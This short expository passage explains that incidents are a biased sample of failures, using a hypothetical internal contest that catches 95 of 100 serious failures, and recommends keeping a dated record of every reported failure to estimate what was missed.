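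Incidents are also a biased sample of failures, because failures that are fixed in time don't cause incidents. Suppose an internal contest finds 95 of 100 serious failures, the company fixes them all, and the other five cause incidents. Someone who looked only at the incidents would conclude that the contest had missed everything. To estimate how much it missed, the company would need to check later incidents against a dated record of every failure staff had reported and what happened to each report.
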